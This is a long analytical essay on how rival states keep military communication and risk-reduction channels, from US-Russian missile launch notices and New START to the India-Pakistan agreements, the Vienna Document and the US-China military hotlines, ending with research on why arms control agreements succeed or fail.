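New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections, regular data exchanges and many notices of missile movements. Inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed.

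In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. The United States retaliated that June by no longer telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were and by withholding technical data from test flights, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). It also revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

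Both sides kept sending the launch notices agreed in 1988. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) confirms that the United States was still sending them and notices of bomber exercises, and that the agreements covering the two kinds of notice remained in force independently of New START. Reuters' *Russia, US warn each other about planned launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles* (2024) reports that Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that each side informed the other and that Russia gave at least 24 hours' warning.

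On November 21, 2024, a month before Karakayev spoke, Russia warned the United States before firing a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the warning went out automatically 30 minutes before the launch, and that Russia had not been obliged to send it because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. The warning shows that Moscow used the channel in the middle of a war, before a real attack, to reduce the chance that Washington would misread the launch. It gave the Americans information that no satellite could have provided before the missile left the ground. It does not prove that Russia was keeping to the 1988 terms, which require a full day's notice.

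The launch notices continued after New START expired in February 2026. When the United States tested a Minuteman III missile a month later, a journalist asked Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, whether Washington had given notice. He replied that the 1988 agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). RTHK's *Russia tests 'world's most powerful missile system'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin said in May it had notified the United States before testing its new Sarmat missile.

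Ryabkov's answer is the stronger evidence, because he was speaking about notices that Russia receives, and a government at odds with Washington has little reason to invent good behaviour by the United States. The Kremlin's statement about the Sarmat needs more caution because it concerns Russia's own conduct. Alberque and colleagues see further evidence in the fact that neither government has accused the other of missing a notice, though both have been quick to complain about other agreements. The notices are secret, so outsiders cannot check how complete or punctual they are.

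In August 2026, 41 governments, including the United States, called on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) gives recent missile tests in the Pacific as the reason. Russia's Foreign Ministry attacked Washington and called the appeal legally unfounded and muddled. But it also defended Russia's record, saying that the appeal was not meant for Russia, which already exchanged such notices with the United States under a 1988 agreement.

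The limits on the arsenals are less secure. Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to them for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty. After the old treaty expired, Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to PBS News. RFE/RL reported that Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, was asked about an informal deal to keep to the limits and told an audience in Washington, "I know of no such agreement."

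On November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council had not agreed by May to an American proposal to exchange launch notices.

### The joint centre that never opened

After the false alarm of 1995, the United States and Russia tried a more ambitious exchange. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information from their early-warning systems, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a plan for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The plan called for 16 Americans and 19 Russians to work there together around the clock, with another 62 Russians in support.

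The centre was to start by covering launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles, as their warning systems detected them, and later add shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries. Unlike the 1988 notices, it would have let a Russian officer whose satellites indicated an attack ask the American at the next desk what the American satellites had detected. An attacker would lie, but two systems are unlikely to make the same technical error at the same moment.

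A second agreement, signed in December 2000, widened the duty to give notice so that it covered almost all space launches and any ballistic missile that flew more than 500 kilometres and rose above 500 kilometres. The country giving notice would also have to confirm each launch within 48 hours.

Neither scheme ran. The new president, George W. Bush, gave priority to missile defence, and officials argued over money, taxes and who would be liable for accidents. Russia then refused to start the wider notices while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. In 2008, Bush told Putin he worried that test launches could cause a misunderstanding that led to nuclear war, but the conversation seems to have had no result. The Obama administration tried again to start the schemes, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

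### Do modest schemes last longer?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements on launch notices have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the two sides lack shared security interests. The American-Russian and NATO-Russian record broadly fits this conclusion.

| Scheme | What each side had to share or allow | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notices, 1988 | Date and areas of long-range missile launches | Still in use in 2026 |
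| Bomber exercise notices, 1989 | One major exercise a year | Still in force in 2025 |
| Joint centre, 2000 | Early-warning data, shared in one building | Never opened |
| Wider launch notices, 2000 | Most ballistic missile and space launches | Never ran |
| New START exchanges, 2010 | Data, notices and inspections | Inspections stopped in 2020, the rest in 2023 |
| NATO-Russia airspace scheme | Shared radar picture of air traffic | Ready in 2011, abandoned in 2014 |

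The explanation needs some qualification, because rivals, or former rivals, can run intrusive schemes while relations are tolerable. New START's inspections were far more intrusive than anything planned for the joint centre, and they worked for nine years. In 1997, China, Russia and three Central Asian states agreed to reduce their forces within 100 kilometres of the Chinese border and to allow four inspections a year. Such schemes seem more fragile when relations worsen, because inspectors need visas and a willing host. They also expose more, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

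Modest schemes can fail too. The Hague Code of Conduct, which is voluntary and now has 145 member countries, asks them to announce their missile and space launches. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008 because the United States and others were not doing the same, Fox News reported in 2010. The United States had been waiting for the two agreements of 2000, which never took effect. The notices were about as undemanding as those of 1988, but only one of the two main powers was sending them. The United States began sending them in 2010, partly to encourage Russia to resume.

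The joint centre's problems also had little to do with the secrets it would have exposed. It needed a building and staff, which raised questions of tax and liability that a one-page message does not. Moscow had wanted cooperation on warning systems partly to dampen American enthusiasm for missile defence, so the centre became part of that wider dispute. The 1988 agreement avoided this because its negotiators had separated it from START.

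Keeping an agreement modest therefore probably helps, but reciprocity and separation from other disputes may matter as much, and we can't tell from half a dozen cases which matters most. An agreement's survival also doesn't prove its value, since a government may keep sending notices for decades simply because it takes so little effort. The 1988 agreement has clearly stayed in use through later crises. Nobody knows whether it has ever prevented a dangerous misreading, because a radar crew that recognises a launch as a test has nothing to report.

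### Lists and missile notices between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan agreed on December 31, 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The agreement followed a dangerous winter two years earlier, when India put more than 500,000 troops into the field for an exercise called Brasstacks. Once a year, each government must give the other a list of its nuclear sites and their coordinates. The exchanges did not begin until 1992 but have continued since, despite repeated crises. Alberque and colleagues still described them as successful in May 2026, a year after the two countries fought for four days.

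A government that leaves a site off its list keeps the location secret but gives up the other side's promise not to bomb it. This should encourage each side to declare the large plants that its rival has probably found already. It gives much less reason to declare a hidden one. Neither side can inspect the other's sites, so neither can confirm that the other's list is complete. The lists mainly help prevent a pilot or planner from hitting a reactor by mistake, and remove any excuse for doing so.

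India and Pakistan took longer to agree on notices of missile tests. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in February 1999 they committed at Lahore to negotiate an agreement on notices. The Kargil fighting began within months. India presented a draft in 2004, during a calmer period, and the two governments signed the agreement on October 3, 2005.

In some ways the agreement is stricter than the American-Soviet one. Each side must give at least 72 hours' notice of a five-day period in which it plans to test a ballistic missile. The testing side sends the notice through foreign ministries and embassies, and must also warn ships and aircraft. A test missile may not cross the border or the Line of Control, fly within 40 kilometres of either or land within 75 kilometres. These distances matter because a missile fired near the border leaves the other side almost no time to work out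 where it is going.

The agreement has serious gaps, however. It does not cover cruise missiles, which both countries have, or ballistic missiles launched from a submerged submarine. One notice can cover several launches, so a government that feared a surprise attack might worry that one was hidden among the tests. India also has to watch for missiles from China, which sends it no such notices.

The study cites interviews from 2022 to 2025 in which senior officials in New Delhi and Islamabad said the other side had failed to announce some tests. Neither government publishes its notices, so the public cannot check these complaints. The stray BrahMos missile of March 2022 sometimes comes up in the same discussion, but the agreement did not require India to announce cruise missile launches, and this one was an accident that India could not have announced in advance.

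The missile agreement was still in place in November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has proved more durable than most political contact between the two governments, though the disputes suggest that they trust each other's notices less than Washington and Moscow seem to.

### Liaison officers in divided Germany

A notice contains only what a government chooses to disclose. The wartime allies in occupied Germany learned more than that about each other, almost by accident, through small military missions. The Soviet commander agreed to exchange these missions with his British, American and French counterparts in 1946 and 1947. The American-Soviet agreement of April 1947 allowed 14 people on each side. The missions were supposed to handle everyday business between the occupation zones, but as the Cold War set in, they became a legal way to watch the other side's army.

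Unarmed Western officers in uniform drove through East Germany in cars with special number plates. They counted tanks on trains, photographed new equipment and noted which barracks were full. Soviet missions did the same in West Germany. Each side closed some areas permanently and others during exercises, and crews often tested these restrictions.

The work was dangerous. In March 1984 an East German army truck rammed a French mission car, killing Sergeant Philippe Mariotti. A year later a Soviet sentry shot Major Nicholson. Even so, the missions operated through the Berlin blockade, the building of the Wall and the tensions of the early 1980s, and closed only when Germany reunited in October 1990.

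The missions probably lasted partly because they were reciprocal. If Moscow had expelled the Western officers, it would have lost its own observers in West Germany. The missions also gave governments reassurance that few notices can offer. An officer who drove past a Soviet tank regiment and found its vehicles parked as usual had good evidence that it was not about to attack. Soviet commanders could not easily have staged this across a whole country every day.

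The example does not easily apply to other cases. The allies set up the missions while jointly occupying a country they had defeated, before they had fully become enemies. It is hard to imagine Washington and Moscow agreeing in 1983 to let each other's officers roam behind the front line.

### The Stockholm Document of 1986

The first general right to inspect military activities in Europe came from a conference of 35 states that opened in Stockholm in January 1984, weeks after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles. The delegates agreed on a text in September 1986.

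The Stockholm Document required each state to:

- publish a calendar of the next year's larger exercises;
- announce land exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead;
- invite observers from all the other states if at least 17,000 troops took part;
- accept up to three inspections a year without any right of refusal.

A state that suspected a hidden exercise could demand an inspection, and the other state had to let inspectors in within 36 hours. They then had 48 hours to look around, on the ground or from the air. The 36-hour deadline made it hard to move a division out of sight before the inspectors arrived.

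Moscow had rejected this kind of inspection for decades as a form of spying. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept such inspections. A year later, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first such inspection on Soviet soil.

The conference shows that rivals can start talks amid hostility, and that it is worth keeping them going until politics change. It is weaker evidence that rivals can reach an agreement while they are still hostile, because Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and his predecessors probably would not have let the inspectors in.

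### What the Vienna Document could not reveal

Its successor, the Vienna Document, dates from 1990, and governments have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. It lowered the threshold for announcing an exercise to 9,000 troops. States also exchange data on their armed forces every December. Under paragraph 16, a state worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation and call a meeting. The commitments are politically but not legally binding.

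In February 2014 Russia used a gap in these rules, which do not require a government to announce an exercise in advance if its own troops get no advance notice either. On February 26 Putin ordered a surprise exercise in western Russia with some 150,000 troops. The next day, soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. At Ukraine's invitation, about 30 countries sent unarmed observers in March, but armed men turned them back at the entrances to Crimea.

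European governments raised concerns about large unannounced exercises and troop concentrations near borders. *Reducing Military Risk in Europe* (Anthony, 2019) found that military contacts with Russia had shrunk since 2014 but had not ended. It proposed that states make better use of the large amount of information they were already exchanging by having officers meet to discuss it.

Russia handed over its yearly data for that exchange on December 15, 2021, about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. In February 2022 Ukraine used paragraph 16 to ask about the Russian forces on its borders, but Russia did not take part. The Baltic states asked Belarus how many troops were there for a joint exercise with Russia, where they were and when they would leave. The State Department later found that Belarus had failed to announce the activity accurately and on time, to invite observers from all member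 states or to consult in good faith.

Better information about troop numbers would have made little difference by then, because satellite photographs had shown the build-up for months. European governments disagreed about whether Putin would use the troops. The measures in the Vienna Document could not settle that, since preparations for an invasion can look identical to an exercise until the soldiers go home or cross the border.

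Russia's silence was hard to interpret because Russia had also stayed away when Ukraine demanded an explanation in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. A government with nothing to hide could easily have explained itself, but refusing to answer is a useful warning only if a state normally answers.

The system has decayed further since then. Russia has provided no yearly data since the December before the invasion and says this is because several other states had stopped sharing information with it. No country tried to inspect anything in Russia in 2024. Reporting has also lapsed through neglect, even without a war. Kyrgyzstan last supplied its data in 2014 and Uzbekistan in 2003.

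Missile notices are better at revealing intentions because a radar crew can check them within minutes. Russia also has a strong interest in keeping the United States from mistaking a test for a nuclear attack, because the mistake could destroy Russia. It had no such interest in being truthful with Ukraine in February 2022, since uncertainty helped conceal the invasion. This difference probably explains why Russia kept the missile notices and abandoned the other system.

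## The Chinese-American military channels since 1998

The strongest historical evidence against the claim comes from China and the United States. Their militaries have set up more than half a dozen channels since 1998, and China has closed or ignored them several times when relations were worst.

### What the agreements require

American and Chinese forces began to encounter each other more often in the 1990s, around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. According to Alberque and colleagues, it requires only a yearly meeting on safety at sea and in the air, with working groups in between and special meetings when needed. Both sides must approve the agenda, and the discussions are confidential. Later agreements added a telephone link, rules of conduct and more meetings.

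| Channel | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Maritime consultation agreement, 1998 | A yearly meeting and working groups |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | 48 hours' notice of a call, except in an emergency |
| Understanding on major military activities, 2014 | Nothing specific, only a framework for voluntary notices |
| Understanding on encounters, 2014, with air rules added in 2015 | Rules of conduct and signals, not legally binding |
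| Crisis notification mechanism, 2015 | A set format for urgent notices over the telephone link, and a yearly review |
| Crisis communication working group, 2020 | Meetings on how to communicate in a crisis |

On paper, the Chinese and American militaries have most of what the American and Soviet navies had. Their rules of 2014 and 2015 resemble those of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, including the ban on aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Crews also have a shared set of signals, which 21 Pacific navies endorsed again at Qingdao in April 2014.

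An article for the U.S. Naval Institute notes that Warner and Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their governments, whereas the Chinese-American texts commit only two ministries. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact. The article recommends an agreement between the governments, signed at a summit. That might be harder to walk away from, but Russia suspended New START even though it was a ratified treaty.

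### Collision and harassment, 2001 and 2009

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged American plane landed on the island, and China held its crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The defence telephone link did not exist yet. Pedrozo, who later gave legal advice in investigations under the 1998 agreement, recounts that the two militaries held a special meeting about the collision in Guam in September and a working group in Beijing in December. The agreement gave officers a place to argue about the collision, but only months after diplomats had ended the crisis.

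The defense phone link between China and the United States was in place by March 8, 2009, when five Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship. One was a navy intelligence ship, two were patrol vessels from civilian agencies, and two were cargo ships. The cargo ships tried to snag the Impeccable's towed cable, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it into an emergency stop. A phone call could have done little, because neither side had misunderstood the other. China wanted the ship to leave, and the United States thought it had the right to stay.

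Both confrontations took place in China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea out to 200 nautical miles where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The United States holds that foreign forces may sail, fly and gather intelligence there without permission. China regards the intelligence gathering as a hostile act that it may forbid. Officers can agree on a safe distance between two ships, but they have no authority to decide whether one of them should be there.

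### From August 2022 to November 2023

China had been cutting back military contacts with the United States for several years before it suspended defence talks in 2022. In 2019 it turned down one of two proposed maritime meetings and stopped answering requests for briefings on the 2014 rules. In 2020 it postponed a regional security dialogue indefinitely. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as Chinese territory. China responded by holding large military exercises around the island and suspending the talks. The channels closed during the most dangerous weeks in years, so they failed the test of staying in use in a crisis.

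On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after the balloon drifted across the United States. The Pentagon said that it immediately requested a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China declined. The Chinese defence ministry replied that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Under the 2008 terms, neither side has to give 48 hours' notice in an emergency, but nothing ensures that the other side will accept the call. Alberque and colleagues say that some attempts to use the link failed because the Communist Party insists on controlling any direct contact with the United States.

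China's refusal to take the call probably did little immediate harm. The balloon had already been shot down, no Chinese forces were nearby, and diplomats from the two countries had spoken the day before. A collision between two warships would have been a harder test of the channel, and an officer planning for one would have learned from the refusal that the other side might not answer.

The channels reopened after President Joe Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, near San Francisco in November 2023. The two militaries used the telephone link in December and held policy talks in Washington in January 2024. Austin spoke with China's new defence minister in April, as Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. The crisis working group, which had first met in 2020, met again in October 2024.

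The improvement did not reach every level. In November 2024 China's defense minister declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). Yet earlier that month Chinese officers had hosted an American delegation in Qingdao for the maritime talks (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). As with the Indian and Pakistani hotlines, working-level contact seems less affected by politics than contact between leaders, although China suspended it too in August 2022.

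### Counting risky intercepts

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the entire previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300.

These figures do not show that incidents soared because the channels were closed, because the count starts almost a year before the suspension of August 2022 and the total alone does not show how many intercepts came afterwards. Even in that first year, the channels were not fully open. Alberque and colleagues write that China had already cancelled the crisis working group and put off the maritime talks.

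The Pentagon also decided for itself which intercepts counted as risky. Its total does not show how many surveillance flights the United States made, so a rise in intercepts might reflect more flights rather than a change in how Chinese pilots behaved. Washington released the figure with photographs and video, apparently in part to embarrass Beijing.

Publicity of this kind can make officers less willing to admit fault. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral at one of the closed American-Soviet naval reviews promised to punish a pilot who had broken the rules, but a Chinese admiral was unlikely to make a similar admission after the world had watched a Chinese fighter fly close to an American B-52 bomber.

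Earlier years don't show a simple link between channels and safety either. In 2012 Pedrozo wrote that Chinese pilots had often intercepted American aircraft since the 2001 collision, but far more professionally than before. The 1998 agreement was in force both at the time of the collision and during the calmer years that followed, so it cannot explain the change by itself. Both sides may have learned more from the death of a pilot in the collision than from the meetings.

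American officials said in 2024 that risky intercepts had become less common since the November 2023 summit. The reopened channels may have helped, but an order from Beijing would explain the drop just as well. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the Pacific, said of the Chinese crews, "I believe they've been directed to be more aggressive". If he was right, their superiors could also direct them to be less aggressive, whether or not American and Chinese officers met.

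### Why China breaks off talks

American officials see the suspensions as a bargaining tactic. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, which Alberque and colleagues quote, concludes that China treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward the United States" and does not value them for keeping the peace. The timing of the breaks supports this view, since most followed American actions over Taiwan, not accidents between the two militaries. The maritime meetings still went ahead after the 2001 collision.

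The United States has also used talks in this way. After Major Nicholson's death in 1985, Weinberger put off that year's naval review with the Soviets from May to November. A 1999 US law also limits contacts with the PLA but allows talks on reducing risks.

Chinese officials explain their reluctance differently. A government white paper of November 2025 condemns "the hypocritical approach of inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for lower nuclear risks. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, quote an earlier Chinese paper that puts "crisis prevention" ahead of "crisis management". They read this as a complaint about American naval patrols near China. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said more bluntly at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away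 from other countries' territory.

Chinese officials also worry that safety rules make close surveillance less risky for the United States and so encourage more of it. That would happen if the risk of collision is what limits the number of flights. Suppose each flight carries a one-in-1,000 risk of collision and Washington will tolerate one collision every four years, which allows 250 flights a year. If better rules cut the risk to one in 2,000, Washington can make 500 flights a year, so China faces twice as much spying and just as many collisions. But if Washington needs only 250 flights a year for its intelligence work, the same rules reduce collisions to one every eight years and do not increase the spying.

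Events after the 2001 collision fit the second case better. American surveillance flights off China resumed that May, according to a CNN report that Pedrozo cites, so the collision and the detention of the crew stopped them only briefly. Danger may still affect how close American pilots are willing to fly, and a Chinese commander could reasonably want to preserve that effect.

China has also objected to the word "incidents". When American officials proposed rules based on the 1972 agreement, China replied that they implied Cold War hostility. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, whose author advised the American delegation in the 1990s, the Americans themselves kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the 1998 title for much the same reason. In 2011 Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, also argued that asking for a special agreement would almost define the relationship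 as one that could not work under normal rules. Since American officials have shared this concern, the objection does not show that China is unusually unwilling to talk.

The American and Chinese explanations can both be true. A government that thinks safety talks mainly help its rival loses little by suspending them, so suspension is a convenient way to punish the rival.

China has accepted detailed obligations with other countries. Its 2009 agreement with Russia requires at least 24 hours' notice of many long-range missile launches and a second notice within 48 hours after the launch. The two governments have extended it to December 2030. But they had settled most of their border disputes by 2009, and the agreement's preamble refers to increasing trust, not preventing nuclear war. With Japan, a rival, China agreed in 2010 to set up a military hotline, but talks broke down in 2012 over disputed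 islands, and the line opened only in 2023. This pattern fits Gray's paradox better than the Soviet-American record does.

### Pedrozo's objections, fourteen years on

In 2012 Pedrozo argued that the United States should not sign an incidents-at-sea agreement with China. Later events have weakened some of his objections and strengthened others.

His warning about prestige and naval budgets has held up least well, because China's navy has grown substantially without the prestige of a formal incidents-at-sea agreement. At the time of his warning, the US Navy had 102 large surface warships to China's 75, and 11 aircraft carriers to China's none. China put its first carrier into service that September and has since added two more. Its navy now has more ships than the US Navy.

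The legal objection has held up much better. Moscow and Washington both wanted their fleets to move freely around the world, so they could agree on how ships should behave wherever they met. Beijing, by contrast, wants American surveillance out of its exclusive economic zone. Alberque and colleagues report that when the United States tried to apply the 2014 and 2015 rules in the South China Sea, China answered that they did not cover waters where it claims sovereignty. Many of the dangerous encounters happen there. Pedrozo suggested that China might come to favour freedom of navigation as its fleet ventured further out, but there is little sign of this so far.

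He also feared that China would use negotiations to demand minimum distances from its coast and then gradually push American ships and aircraft further away. But the rules of 2014 and 2015 set no such distances, and American surveillance continued. Washington negotiated safety rules with Beijing without giving up its legal position.

Between 2005 and 2009, Pedrozo wrote, most of the harassment came from China's civilian maritime agencies, which later left much of it to cargo ships and trawlers. A navy-to-navy agreement would cover none of these vessels. China still does not apply the Pacific navies' signalling code to its coast guard. The US Coast Guard has taken part in the maritime talks, including those in November 2025 and May 2026, but the American statements on those two meetings describe the Chinese delegations only as PLA representatives (DVIDS, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command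 hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, 2025; U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026).

This gap matters less in the air, where military pilots fly the intercepts. The 2015 air rules applied to those pilots, yet risky intercepts later increased. That supports another of Pedrozo's arguments, that the existing rules were good enough if China followed them, and that it would probably ignore new ones too.

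He was too pessimistic about encounters between warships. Alberque and colleagues judge that navies have used the signalling code fairly successfully, partly because many of them already knew the American-Soviet signals. But the code, like the 1972 rules, does little to stop deliberate harassment.

### A call in 2019 and a missile notice in 2024

China has sometimes used these channels voluntarily. In 2019, eleven years after the two sides set up the defence telephone link, China first started a call on it. Until then, American officials had made almost all the effort, including successful calls in 2018 by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the navy. The 2019 call shows that the PLA can get permission to use the link when its leaders want to, so bureaucracy is not the only obstacle.

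On September 25, 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. China said it had notified "relevant countries" beforehand, and press reports named the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. The notice was useful to Washington because an unannounced missile over the Pacific would have been far more alarming than one of China's usual tests over its own territory. China also issues routine warnings to ships and aircraft before missile tests, but these, like the warnings under the 1972 agreement, need not mention a missile.

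Alberque and colleagues think that China was probably more open than usual because the test was so exceptional and it feared criticism from its neighbours. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. They suggest several reasons why Beijing has avoided a standing agreement with Washington:

- Notices would tell American intelligence when to watch.
- Chinese missiles do not normally fly east, and American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory.
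- Regular notices would draw attention to how often China tests. In 2021 it launched more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined.

The 2024 notice is still good evidence that China will share sensitive information with a rival when staying silent looks more dangerous or embarrassing than sharing it. But the United States cannot count on another notice, because China did not promise one.

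### The channels in 2026

Regular meetings have continued into President Trump's second term. The maritime working group met in April 2025, during a trade war, and again that November, according to Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*. In December 2025 officials held their nineteenth round of defence policy talks, a series that began in 2005, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). The maritime group returned to Hawaii in May 2026. The Chinese navy said that the delegates had reviewed how both sides were carrying out the rules on encounters, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. This is a modest improvement on 2019, when China was not answering requests for briefings about the same rules.

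Senior commanders have started talking too. Paparo, now head of US forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin at a conference held in Victoria, Canada, from August 31 to September 2, 2026. Yang leads the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, which would direct operations against Taiwan. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, called it their first bilateral meeting. The Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Daily linked the timing to the coming summit between Trump and Xi. In a crisis over Taiwan, these two officers would have the greatest need to reach each other, so knowing each other could matter more than another round of policy talks.

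At the summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The crisis working group then met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the delegates discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Neither that account nor the Chinese one mentions a signed memorandum.

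The American side calls the working group annual, but China's defence ministry counted the November session as the fourth. If the count starts with the first meeting in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years. On November 13, the ministry's spokesman neither confirmed nor denied reports that the US defence secretary and Paparo might soon visit China, but said the two sides were coordinating on talks at various levels.

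Much of this activity took place around friendly meetings between the two presidents, so it provides little evidence on whether Yang would take a call from Paparo if Beijing suspended military talks again over another American visit to Taiwan.

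## What comparisons across many agreements show

People who argue that hostile militaries can talk usually cite the hotline of 1963, the naval agreement of 1972 or the launch notices of 1988, which are well known because they lasted. Proposals that got no answer and lines that fell out of use left little record, so these examples cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

### Counting the attempts that failed

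Suppose that 100 pairs of hostile states have forces in regular contact. In 40 pairs, one side proposes a channel. Twenty proposals lead to an agreement, and five of those channels are still in use ten years later, so only one proposal in eight produces a lasting channel. A historian who studies only those five will find that every one lasted despite hostility, but will miss the 35 proposals that produced no lasting channel and the 60 pairs in which nobody made a proposal.

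A fair sample would include all 100 pairs and record refusals, failed negotiations and agreements that nobody carried out. It would also count dangerous incidents with and without a channel. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* does part of this by listing every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with signature dates for those that were signed.

*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013) examines 43 negotiations between 1945 and 2010, including those that failed. Thirty-five of them, or 81 percent, ended in an agreement. Seven of the eight that dealt only with transparency reached one, and the exception was probably the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack. Only three of the five negotiations purely about conventional weapons succeeded.

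These rates are high partly because Nelson counted only negotiations that took place. Moscow ignored the American offer of naval talks for more than two and a half years, but the talks appear on the list only as a success. If Moscow had never answered, the talks would not be on the list. The list also leaves out negotiations that did not involve the United States. Students coded the cases, and Nelson acknowledges that a second, independent coding would have been better.

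Refusals to talk are probably most common when trust is lowest. Weisiger (2024) explains in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that looks eager to negotiate may lead its rival to expect concessions elsewhere. Hotlines can have the same problem. The more Washington stresses the importance of its line to Beijing, the more effectively Beijing can show resolve by not answering. Weisiger also doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more willing to negotiate, although the Cuban Missile Crisis did.

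### Vaynman's 225 agreements

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her definition covers more than bargains between bitter rivals. It includes the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany, and agreements between states on fairly good terms, since today's ally may become an enemy.

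Vaynman's statistical tests compare pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing, which avoids the worst of the selection problem. For each agreement, she records how much the parties had to reveal, from simple reports to inspections. She also looks for political change inside each country, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle, demonstrations, riots or strikes. Finally, she tries to account for what the two states believed about each other beforehand, which is the hardest part of the theory to test because nobody can observe such beliefs directly.

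Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes agreements more likely because it makes each side less sure of what the other wants. This can happen in two ways:

- **Hedging.** A government thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its neighbour would cheat, so an informal understanding is enough. After a coup next door, it puts the chance at 40 percent. It now wants a written agreement, but light monitoring will do, such as an exchange of reports.
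- **Taking a calculated risk.** A government is 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat, so it does not bother to negotiate. A new leader takes over, and the figure drops to 60 percent. Cheating is still the likelier outcome, but an agreement has become worth trying if inspectors can catch violations early.

The percentages for the governments' new estimates are only illustrations. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the research, covered 1816 to 2007 and found that both leadership change and public unrest made agreements more likely, after allowing for other causes. But agreements are so rare that even a large relative increase may be small in absolute terms. If two rivals had a one-in-200 chance of signing an agreement in an ordinary year, doubling it would raise it only to one in 100.

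### A hotel room in Miami

Vaynman's main case is the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. On September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in Miami to decide how strictly to verify compliance. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and Republican losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman infers that they too wondered whether their rival's policy was about to change, though she concedes that precise accounts are scarce. The two leaders signed the treaty that December, with extensive inspections, and she thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped bring this about.

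This explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one, that trust increased. A government that goes from 90 to 60 percent sure that its rival would cheat has become both less certain and more trusting. By September 1987 the Americans had good reasons to trust Gorbachev a little more, since he had accepted inspections of military exercises at Stockholm a year earlier. Hedging provides a better test of the theory, because in that case agreements should become more likely as trust falls.

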